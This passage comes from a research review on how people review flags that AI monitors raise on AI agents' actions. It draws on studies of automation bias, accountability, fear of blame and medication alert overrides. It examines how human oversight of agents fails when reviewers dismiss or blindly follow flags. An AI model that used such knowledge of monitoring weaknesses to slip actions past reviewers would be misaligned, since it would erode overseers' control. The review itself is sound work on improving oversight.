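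The incentive also needed repeating. In the earlier version, participants read the payment rule only once, at the start, and money had no significant effect on declining with or without AI. The later version added reminders but also stopped asking participants to rate their confidence after each answer, so the reminders may not explain the whole improvement.

Those confidence ratings are worrying because a reviewer who feels that sure has little reason to look further or ask a colleague. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants with access to the AI averaged 76, compared with 30 for those without it. When participants' own money was at stake, the averages were 74 and 38, so people with bad advice were still about twice as confident as people with no advice.

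The experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from checking. In the version with reminders, money did not improve the accuracy of people without AI, so it didn't make participants better at remembering films. Those with AI did better mainly by not following its advice. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere, and people who ignored the AI and trusted their own memory would have produced the same figures. Since almost all the advice was wrong, the experiments also can't show whether participants would have kept following good advice.

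### Answering to a manager for AI's mistakes

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz report six experiments with 1,370 participants on AI complacency, their term for failing to check AI output that may contain errors. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and decided whether to accept four social media posts that an AI had written for a clothes shop. Two posts contradicted the client's instructions, one by stating the shop never closed and the other by offering free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they must verify the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client.

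The other experiments used a summary of customer feedback, an email from a car dealership, a refund request, a clinic's schedule and a warranty claim. In all six experiments, participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency. In the three that tested whether this affected decisions, more complacent participants were also more likely to accept the false output. Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency.

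Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. They randomly assigned people to high or low accountability, but their main analyses use each person's own rating of how accountable they felt. As with the pilots, careful people may both feel accountable and check more. The high-accountability instructions also told people to verify thoroughly, which could increase checking even if nobody had to justify anything.

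The effect on decisions also looks small. Felt accountability had no significant direct relationship with accepting or rejecting a false output, only an indirect one through complacency. In the first experiment, the stricter instructions raised felt accountability by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. If the indirect relationship is causal and accountability works in no other way, the reported coefficients imply that these instructions would lower a 50% chance of accepting the post about opening hours to about 48%. In the car dealership experiment, where the instructions raised felt accountability by 2.76 points, the same calculation gives a drop from 50% to about 43%.

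Accountability may have a larger effect when people are busy. In the refund experiment, feeling unaccountable was most strongly associated with complacency when participants had a complicated procedure to follow and read that other urgent work was waiting. With a simpler procedure or a lighter load, the association was weaker and not statistically significant. However, participants only read about the urgent work. A reviewer with a real queue may be unable to check more, however accountable they feel.

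The clinic experiment changed teamwork and stakes together, so either could explain its result. The team version of the scenario stated that mistakes could disrupt operations, while the solo version stated that they would have minimal impact. More complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's schedule in the team version, but not in the solo version. Shared responsibility could explain this difference. Cummings argues that people put in less effort when they share a task, and that a computer may come to seem like another member of the group who can carry some of the responsibility. If the difference came from the stakes instead, complacency did more harm when mistakes mattered more, which is the opposite of what the checking view predicts.

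In the warranty experiment, half the participants read that the company would judge them as employees on whether they followed its claims procedure, whatever the outcome. The other half read that it would judge them on results, such as customer satisfaction. Complacent participants were more inclined to accept the AI's faulty letter when judged on procedure, but not when judged on results. Le and Kunz take this as support for outcome accountability.

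Earlier work by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, cited in *Check the box!*, found the reverse: process accountability improved performance and outcome accountability did not. The two findings may be compatible, because following a procedure differs from explaining how one weighed the evidence. A reviewer can complete a checklist without thinking about the case, but would struggle to explain a decision about a log they had never opened. In *Check the box!*, outcome accountability also did not clearly reduce errors overall. It made no significant difference to how inclined participants of average complacency were to accept the letter.

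### A warning compared with a reminder

An organisation could also tell reviewers what might be wrong with the monitor instead of telling them they will have to answer for the result. *Check the box!* compared these approaches with 93 participants, most of them students. Each participant chose the five best of ten job applicants, first for a marketing post and then for a post running a psychosocial facility. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly using AI, and made three planted errors in each task: it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

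One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
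|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second task | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning roughly doubled checking on the two measures in the upper rows but did not significantly change many other measures of time and clicks. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any of these measures, but a benefit as large as the warning's cannot be ruled out. For detailed pages in the first task, the 95% confidence interval for the reminder's effect runs from about 4 fewer pages to 8 more.

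After the reminder, people in the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, averaging 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.6 for the group with basic instructions. But their recorded clicks showed no significant increase in checking. This is a good reason to distrust research that relies on people's own reports of how accountable they felt or how carefully they worked.

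Neither message led to significantly better choices. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages did choose better, but they may already have been more capable or more interested. The warning did raise participants' ratings of their own decisions, from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5.

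The warning may have done more than the reminder because it gave people something to look for. Telling reviewers that a mistake will be their fault gives them a motive to search, but they may still not know where the monitor tends to fail. *Check the box!* describes a flight experiment consistent with this explanation. People who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than people who were only prompted to verify it. Pairs of crew members were just as prone to automation bias as individuals.

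### Whether there is anything better to check

Accountability can improve a decision only if the reviewer can get better evidence. Skitka's students had gauges on the same screen as the aid and knew the gauges were always right, so they could catch a wrong recommendation at a glance. People answering the film questions had no comparable evidence, and the incentive mostly led them to drop the AI's advice. An engineer reviewing a flagged deletion is somewhere between these cases. The log may show whose jobs the command would delete, but if it doesn't show what the user agreed to, the engineer has to ask, because reading the log more carefully won't help.

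The case for accountability is therefore strongest for short tasks in which reviewers were not already accountable and could quickly consult a reliable source. Even for those tasks, the best evidence comes from students, and the one experiment with professional pilots found no significant benefit from imposing accountability. A gain of a few percentage points could still be valuable where one missed action would destroy a database, if the gain comes from checking. But a reviewer who fears legal liability for a miss can protect themselves more easily by stopping every flagged action without opening the log.

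## The view that accountable people choose what they can defend

According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, Tetlock's early work on accountability assumes that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. If so, a reviewer who expects questions will favour the decision that is easiest to justify to the questioner, which may not be the best one. For example, a reviewer who stops every flagged action can't be accused of ignoring a warning.

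Depending on which mistake brings blame, the easiest choice to justify may be to obey the monitor or to ignore it. In the earlier example with S = 10 and H = 50, blame worth 100 for wrongly dismissing a flag made it safer for the reviewer to stop every flagged action. Now suppose the reviewer's colleagues complain loudly about delays but rarely trace damage back to the person who allowed it. If the blame of 100 falls on wrongly stopping an action instead, the threshold becomes

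(10 + 100) / (10 + 100 + 50) = 69%,

and the reviewer will dismiss nearly everything. The reviewer can hold the same opinion of the monitor in both cases.

Wrong dismissals are usually easier to discover than wrong stops. If a reviewer dismisses a flag and the command destroys a database, investigators will find the flag. If the reviewer stops a harmless command, it may be hard to show that it was harmless, because it never ran. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe a similar problem for intelligence analysts, whose sound warnings can look mistaken because officials acted on them. Analysts can also defend false alarms by saying "I-made-the-right-mistake", on the grounds that underestimating an enemy is much worse than overestimating one. A reviewer with a low S and a high H could correctly use the same defence, but a reviewer who had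 never opened a log could use it too.

### When having to answer improves judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability helps. It is more likely to help when people are told early that they will be held accountable, don't know their audience's views, and expect to be asked how they decided rather than how things turned out.

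These conditions matter because without them people have easier ways to satisfy an audience. Someone who knows what their manager thinks can just agree. Tetlock told Government Executive that some people do this deliberately and return to their own opinion once the audience is gone. Someone who has already acted can't change the decision, so they look for reasons they were right, which makes them more rigid. Tetlock calls this post-decisional bolstering and contrasts it with preemptive self-criticism, in which people anticipate objections to their own reasoning.

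With reviewers of flags, the timing is easy to arrange, but the audience's views are harder to hide. An organisation that pays for a monitor and sets its sensitivity has already hinted to reviewers which actions it wants stopped. Auditors seem to respond to such hints. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilks in which junior auditors considered whether a client could stay in business. Those who knew their supervisor's opinion were more likely to provide evidence that supported it. Similarly, Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports that accountability sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated campaign meeting to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable instead of the most accurate information.

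Researchers disagree more about whether to judge people on process or on outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers give the case against each. Process accountability can turn into a ritual in which people spend their effort convincing superiors that they have been rigorous. Outcome accountability can punish people for bad luck, and it encourages them to manipulate the measure. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company.

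The strongest evidence for outcome accountability is Chang, Atanasov and colleagues' *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability, or to none, for a ten-month tournament. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest, and holding people to outcomes improved their accuracy. But a forecasting tournament can eventually score every forecast, whether or not the event happens. An organisation that judges reviewers on outcomes will see most of the harmful actions they let through but few of the harmless ones they stopped. That gives reviewers a reason to stop more actions, even if they get no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

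### Choosing an algorithm to look objective

An algorithm can make a decision easier to defend because people think it has no personal interest in the result. Aghazadeh and colleagues tested how the need to justify a figure changed people's use of an algorithm's advice. Their 410 participants were online workers rather than auditors. Each imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs and the prices of similar homes. Half imagined using the estimate to decide whether to sell. The other half imagined reporting it on a business loan application, where a lender could question it.

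Participants then saw a second estimate, always 6% below their own, from either a website's algorithm or a human estate agent, and gave a final figure. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it fully.

| Adviser and purpose | No accuracy rate shown | 90% accuracy rate shown |
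|---|---|---|
| Estate agent, deciding whether to sell | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |

When participants saw no accuracy rate, they gave the algorithm much more weight for a loan application than for a possible sale (p < 0.01). The purpose made no difference to the weight they gave the estate agent. Showing the accuracy rate raised the estate agent's influence on loan applications from 0.58 to 0.79 but did not raise the algorithm's. Aghazadeh and colleagues argue that people who must justify a figure examine a 90% accuracy rate more closely, and that they count the 10% of errors against an algorithm more than against a person. They also suggest that the algorithm's influence may already have been near its limit. Since the estate agent's influence reached 0.79,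 the algorithm's could probably have risen at least a little further.

The researchers hadn't predicted the algorithm's advantage in loan applications, so they ran another experiment to explain it. They asked 101 people to choose between the estate agent and the algorithm for a loan application. Of those whose goal was an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those whose goal was an accurate one. Participants overall thought the estate agent was more prone to bias and the algorithm slightly more prone to error. Some may therefore have chosen the algorithm because it would look fair, even though they expected it to make more mistakes.

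The evidence is only suggestive. The loan application raised participants' concern about justifying the advice only from 3.44 to 3.82 on a seven-point scale. A loan application also differs from a sale in other ways, such as being a legal document. In the follow-up, the difference in how strongly people preferred each adviser was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04).

In the experiment by Commerford and colleagues, professional auditors gave less weight to evidence from a machine than to evidence from a human specialist. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite other audit research in which people discounted algorithms' advice, especially when a regulator's inspection was likely. Auditors may expect an inspector to prefer a human specialist, while a homeowner may expect a lender to prefer a formula. This explanation fits both results, but it is too easy to apply after the fact. To test it,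 researchers would have to establish what the audience accepts before seeing what people choose.

### Working where the inspector will look

Auditors in the United States answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a sample of their work. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned how many hours to spend on each of a client's accounts. Auditors planned about 7 more hours on trade receivables (money that customers owe the client) when an inspection of that account was likely than when it was unlikely, although the risk of error in the account was the same in both cases. They also moved hours away from accounts that were more likely to contain errors but less likely to be inspected.

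In the receivables alone, accountability appeared to make auditors check more carefully, but over the whole audit it made them check in the wrong places. The experiment recorded planned hours, so it can't show how many errors the auditors would have missed.

In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar studied similar choices and the decisions that followed them. Over 20 rounds, participants played auditors with two clients, one more likely to have misstated its accounts. They decided how much effort to spend on each client and whether to approve its accounts. Some participants could be inspected, more often for their work on the riskier client, and penalized for too little effort. Bhaskar set the payments so that the most profitable choices were the same with and without inspections.

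Inspections increased participants' effort only on the riskier client and led to more bad decisions about the safer one. Bhaskar counted a decision as bad when a participant approved accounts despite a signal that the accounts very probably contained a serious error, which is close to dismissing a reliable flag. Further analysis suggested that the prospect of inspection made participants anxious and drew their attention to the client most likely to be inspected. In a supplementary study where participants had more resources, Bhaskar found little sign of this harm.

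If an organisation audits only its most serious cases, people reviewing flags may put more effort into those and make worse decisions on the rest, at least when they are short of time. Judging their process instead of their outcomes doesn't remove this risk. PCAOB inspectors focus on whether auditors followed the standards rather than on whether the accounts later proved right, yet most American audit partners still try to predict which audits the inspectors will pick, according to research by Houston and Stefaniak that Bhaskar cites.

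### What mock jurors hold against doctors

The easiest choice to defend in court depends on how jurors treat someone who disagreed with a machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one case, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sued. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

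The radiologist made the same mistake in all three versions. Compared with having no AI, an AI that correctly flagged the bleeding raised the share of jurors siding with the patient by almost 20 percentage points, while an AI that also missed it lowered the share by about 6 points. A radiologist who wanted to avoid losing a lawsuit would therefore have a reason to report whatever the AI flags, and perhaps to look less hard when it flags nothing.

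Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rates. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling jurors how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says that people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI once they know that it makes mistakes. This could matter a great deal for a monitor whose flags are usually false alarms, because a juror who hears only that it warned the reviewer may think it is much more accurate than it is.

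The radiologist's procedure matters too. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist found nothing. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after receiving the AI's feedback, a procedure described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

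The radiologist missed the bleeding both times, so reading the scan twice didn't help the patient. But it made the dismissal easier to defend, because it showed that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. In real hospitals, a first reading might help doctors catch an AI's mistakes, but it might also commit them to an opinion that they then defend against a correct flag, as Tetlock's account of bolstering suggests. The experiment measured jurors' reactions, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

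Some advice also conflicts with normal practice. In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested that American law might discourage doctors from following an AI's unusual recommendations, because courts tend to favour the established standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this idea on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

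Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the AI recommended, and the doctor's response | US lay people | German lay people | German physicians |
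|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The article gives the German physicians' average for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The table gives 6.07, which fits the article's comparisons with the other averages.

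All three groups thought rejecting standard advice was less reasonable than accepting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, their judgments of accepting and rejecting its advice did not differ significantly.

The American averages suggest this is because the AI's support and normal practice each gave a doctor some protection. Among doctors who gave the standard dose, those whose choice matched the AI's advice scored 0.42 points higher (5.45 against 5.03), and the gap was the same among those who gave a non-standard dose (5.16 against 4.74). Giving the standard dose added 0.29 whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who rejected standard advice gave a non-standard dose and so lost both protections, while one who rejected non-standard advice gave the standard dose and lost only the AI's support.

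A safety flag will often resemble standard advice, because most organisations would consider it normal practice to stop and check a dangerous action. If so, dismissing the flag is the hardest decision to defend.

The claim that it makes no difference whether doctors accept or reject non-standard advice is less secure for the German physicians than for the American lay people. Tacconelli and colleagues counted two averages as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, which is about 0.8 points for the American participants. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point difference between accepting and rejecting standard advice. For the American lay people, the 95% confidence interval for non-standard advice runs from 0.14 points in favour of rejecting it to 0.41 in favour of accepting it, which rules out a 0.71-point difference. For the 248 German physicians, it runs from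 0.20 in favour of rejecting to 0.75 in favour of accepting, so a substantial preference for accepting the advice remains possible.

These experiments show what people might punish, but doctors may not know this. A doctor who shares the legal scholars' worry could reject an AI's unusual advice for fear of a lawsuit, even if jurors would treat following and rejecting it alike. The patient also came to harm in every version, so no juror judged a doctor who followed a false alarm and gave a healthy patient needless treatment.

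### Judges with a recommendation to point to

Bail decisions in Kentucky provide evidence from judges making real decisions that could damage their reputations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Pretrial officers used the same checklist throughout to classify defendants as at low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but it included no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

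This sequence lets Albright separate two reasons why a judge might follow an algorithm. The recommendation contained no new information for a judge who already knew the risk level, so it should have changed nothing if judges use algorithms only to predict behaviour. But it could change how much blame a judge expected. In Albright's model, a judge requires money when

P(misconduct) × cost of blame for misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detaining someone.

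The probability on the left is the chance of misconduct if the judge doesn't require money, and the one on the right is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge does. Judges face blame when someone they released without money bail commits a crime, but nobody can show that a detained defendant would have behaved well. A judge who can say that the law recommended release has less to fear from blame, and so is likely to require money less often.

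After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting level of 31%. Some of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider risk levels they had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

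Fear of blame is only one possible explanation. A judge who rejected the recommendation had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges may also have thought they should follow the legislature's policy. Albright had no direct measure of what judges feared and relied instead on anecdotes, such as judges in New York City routinely saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

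The Kentucky judges moved towards releasing people, so caution alone doesn't explain their behaviour. Reviewers of AI agents may react the same way when a monitor passes an action. If the action later causes harm, they can say that the monitor didn't flag it, so they have less reason to check the action themselves.

Albright also gives examples of the opposite pressure. After a man released on low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it would be to learn that a tool had rated someone high risk and then just "let them go".

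Events unrelated to a case can also change how much blame a judge expects. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Their *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022) finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Handing over an unpleasant decision

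If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should be especially willing to delegate decisions that hurt someone. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine managing hundreds of software engineers. Some had to predict the engineers' performance so the company could promote the best, and others so it could dismiss the worst. They could make the predictions themselves or leave the decision to an algorithm. Half of the experimental groups could test the algorithm first.

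As Maasland and Weißmüller had predicted, respondents tended to delegate dismissals to the algorithm more often than promotions. But this depended heavily on whether respondents could test the algorithm and how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. The researchers conclude that the type of decision had only a limited effect and that aversion to algorithms outweighed the wish to avoid blame.

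This result counts against a simple version of the defensibility view, in which people hand a decision to a machine whenever it might attract blame. It is a weak test of the view as a whole because nobody lost a job, no dismissed engineer could complain, and respondents didn't have to explain themselves to an employer. Delegating can also look irresponsible. Maasland and Weißmüller point out that a manager who knowingly lets a flawed algorithm dismiss people may feel guilty, and in their experiment anyone who tested the algorithm could see its mistakes.

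A reviewer of flags can't avoid responsibility by declining to consult the monitor, because it has already given its result and somebody else may be able to read that result.

### A serious flag on the record

Suppose a monitor flags a command as extremely dangerous and the system keeps a permanent record of the flag. With S = 10 and H = 500, stopping the command is better for the organisation if the chance of harm is above 2.0%. If only 1% of such flags are right, the average loss is 9.9 from stopping the command and 5 from letting it run, so a reviewer with no other evidence should dismiss the flag.

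Now suppose the reviewer expects blame worth 1,000 if they dismiss the flag and harm follows. Their private threshold falls to

10 / (10 + 500 + 1,000) = 0.7%,

so they will stop the command. On these assumptions, reviewers will follow some serious flags that they ought to dismiss. Most of those decisions will never look like mistakes, because the command didn't run and nothing went wrong.

This view's prediction is harder to distinguish from good judgment when flags are more accurate. If 8.3% of flags are right, stopping the command is best for both the reviewer and the organisation, so researchers can't tell from a count of overrides whether reviewers are protecting the system or themselves.

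An experimenter could separate the desire to be right from the desire for a defensible decision by varying who sees the flag. Every reviewer would have to explain each decision to a manager, but only some of the managers could see what the monitor flagged. The stakes, the evidence and the need for an explanation would be the same for everyone. Reviewers who are trying to find the right answer should make about the same decisions in both groups, while those who want a decision they can defend should follow more flags, including more wrong ones, when the manager can see them.

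If this view is right, reviewers would also lean toward what they know their manager wants. They would stop more actions if the manager cares most about avoiding disasters. If the manager has spent the week complaining about blocked work, they would let more through, even when the flag is serious. Reviewers who are unsure which mistake the manager would punish may pass the case to someone more senior, even when checking the log would have settled the question in a minute, because involving a second person spreads the blame.

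Reviewers might also write longer explanations when they dismiss serious flags but look at no more evidence. An organisation that measured care by the length of those explanations would then think accountability was working. It would learn more by checking whether reviewers opened the log before deciding.

None of the experiments with mock jurors, homeowners or auditors involved reviewers handling real flags with their jobs at stake, and the Kentucky judges were following a recommendation to release people rather than a warning. It is also unclear how long a reviewer could keep stopping all flagged work. With eleven false alarms for every correct flag, colleagues would soon complain about the delays, and dismissing flags could become easier to defend than following them.

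## The view that overrides reflect the quality of the flags

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that prescribing software shows them, including warnings of serious harm. Many researchers in clinical informatics, the study of computing in medicine, say this is because most of the warnings aren't worth acting on. If they are right, a high override rate is evidence that the monitor produces poor flags, and we don't need distrust of machines or fear of blame to explain it. Labeling a flag "severe" won't reduce overrides if most severe flags are also wrong.

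Research on alarms in other settings supports this view. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues cite work showing that false alarms make people less responsive to later ones. They suggest that people may respond at a rate that matches how often responding is useful.

That habit tracks the quality of the flags, but it is a poor policy. In the earlier example, 18 of 218 flags are right. A reviewer who stops 8.3% of the flagged actions without looking into any of them will stop 18, of which only one or two are harmful. Without better evidence, the reviewer should stop either all 218 or none, depending on how serious each kind of mistake is.

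### How a medication alert reaches the prescriber

Most of these alerts come from simple rules. A hospital licenses a database of risky drug combinations, and when a doctor orders a drug, the software checks whether it forms one of those combinations with the patient's other drugs.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. The system compares each new drug order with the patient's other orders from seven days before to seven days after. A committee of doctors and pharmacists has sorted the risky drug pairs into three groups. For a "very severe" pair, a window interrupts the doctor and shows the two drugs, the severity and the possible consequences, with a button for more detail. To continue with the order, the doctor must type a reason and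 enter a password.

Prescribers elsewhere may see much less. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the software that Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore used in 2013 and 2014. Alerts appeared only when the prescriber tried to sign all the orders from a session. If one drug triggered several alerts, they appeared together in the same font and colour, above one button to erase the order and another to override all the alerts. The prescriber had to click on "Details" to find out exactly which drugs interacted and how badly.

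### Why Leuven's doctors overrode "very severe" alerts

Doctors in Leuven received 38,409 very severe alerts in the two years from January 2019 and overrode 88.2% of them. Hospital pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of them.

Half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners. In most cases the doctor was switching the patient from one to the other, and the software raised an alert because both orders fell within its two-week window. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found only 88 (1.1%) in which the patient was really receiving both drugs. They sent the doctor a recommendation for each of these, and the doctors accepted all 88.

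Almost another third of the alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The software took no account of the patient's heart tracing, and doctors often explained that the tracing was normal or that they were already monitoring it.

If 3.2% of the overridden alerts deserved action, changing every one of those orders would have been better only if a missed interaction was more than about 30 times as bad as a needless change. For the blood thinners, it would have to be more than 90 times as bad. Doctors could also do better than any blanket policy, because they knew whether they were switching drugs.

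These doctors had to justify each override in writing, and pharmacists read many of the justifications, so on the defensibility view we might expect them to follow more alerts. The figures are only weak evidence against that view, because a doctor who could write "no concurrent therapy" had an excellent defence. Leuven also had no comparison group of doctors who could override very severe alerts without giving a reason.

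The doctors accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, compared with 11.8% of the software's alerts. They may have been responding to quality, because the pharmacists had removed nearly all the false alarms, or they may prefer a person's warning to a machine's. To separate the two explanations, the hospital would have to send some of the pharmacists' recommendations as if they came from the software.

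The review is limited because the pharmacists worked for the same hospital, read the doctors' own reasons, and covered fewer than half of the overrides. Still, the blood-thinner result depends mostly on a simple fact, whether the patient was taking both drugs.

Other studies have found similarly poor alerts. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts from the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital, where doctors overrode 92.9% of them. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse compared each alert with the patient's records. They judged only 7.3% of the alerts clinically appropriate, but found 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate.

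The Seoul figures describe some of the worst alerts. To study the alerts they expected to be least relevant, the researchers sampled from 20 medication alerts that doctors frequently overrode (*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*). They also counted an alert as overridden if a doctor obeyed it but then ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of the same department, examined all 102,887 alerts over 18 months and found an override rate of 63.8%.

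### The alerts doctors were wrong to dismiss

The largest study to judge overrides by type of alert is harder to reconcile with the view that overrides reflect the quality of the flags. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger, Slight and colleagues, 2018) covered nearly 340,000 overrides over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all types of alert, the researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate.

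That average combines very different results. Overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate 98% of the time, but overrides of alerts that recommended a substitute drug because of the patient's kidney function were almost never appropriate.

We can compare these judgments with override rates from the team's earlier outpatient study, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians in that study received 157,483 alerts and overrode 82,889 of them (53%). About half of those overrides were appropriate. The table shows the four alert types that clinicians overrode most often.

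| Reason for the alert | Override rate, outpatients | Appropriate share of overrides, inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital prefers another drug | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 26.4% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 2.2% |
| Patient's allergy | 77.4% | 96.5% |

Clinicians dismissed kidney alerts and allergy alerts about equally often, although nearly all of the kidney dismissals were wrong and nearly all of the allergy dismissals were right. The figures imply that at least 76% of the kidney alerts deserved action and at least 74% of the allergy alerts did not. If clinicians were responding to the quality of each type, they should have followed far more of the kidney alerts.

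The comparison is rough because it combines outpatients' override rates with judgments about inpatients, but the allergy half is well supported. Slight and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 81% of allergy alerts for inpatients and 77% for outpatients, and that more than 96% of those overrides were appropriate. Often the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) covers drug interaction alerts in primary care practices in Boston's Harvard network. The practices had screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato, Wong and colleagues, 2020) examines more than 16,000 alerts from a newly installed commercial system.

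| Alerts | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, all types (Nanji and colleagues' earlier study) | 53% | about half |
| Primary care, screened interactions (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | 60% | 68.2% |
| Inpatients (Nanji and colleagues) | 73.3% | about 60% |
| "Very severe" interactions (Van De Sijpe and colleagues) | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| All interactions (Edrees and colleagues) | nearly 96% | 45.4% |
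| High-priority interactions (Edrees and colleagues) | 87% | 0.5% |

If the quality of alerts explained override rates, the hospitals with the highest override rates should also have the largest shares of justified overrides. The table doesn't show this pattern. However, each team used its own standard to judge whether overrides were justified, and some reviewed unusual samples. For example, the 68.2% in the primary care study comes from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

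Part of the gap between Leuven's 96.8% and the 0.5% for high-priority interactions may come from the standard of judgment, because Leuven's pharmacists were deciding whether to contact a colleague, whereas Edrees and colleagues reviewed patients' charts afterward. The alerts also differed, since a label such as "high-priority" marks a dangerous pair of drugs in one hospital and a pair that the patient never took together in another.

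### Whether severity gets through

Sorting alerts by severity can change how people respond. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over a year. Both used the same service to detect drug interactions, but only one displayed alerts differently according to severity.

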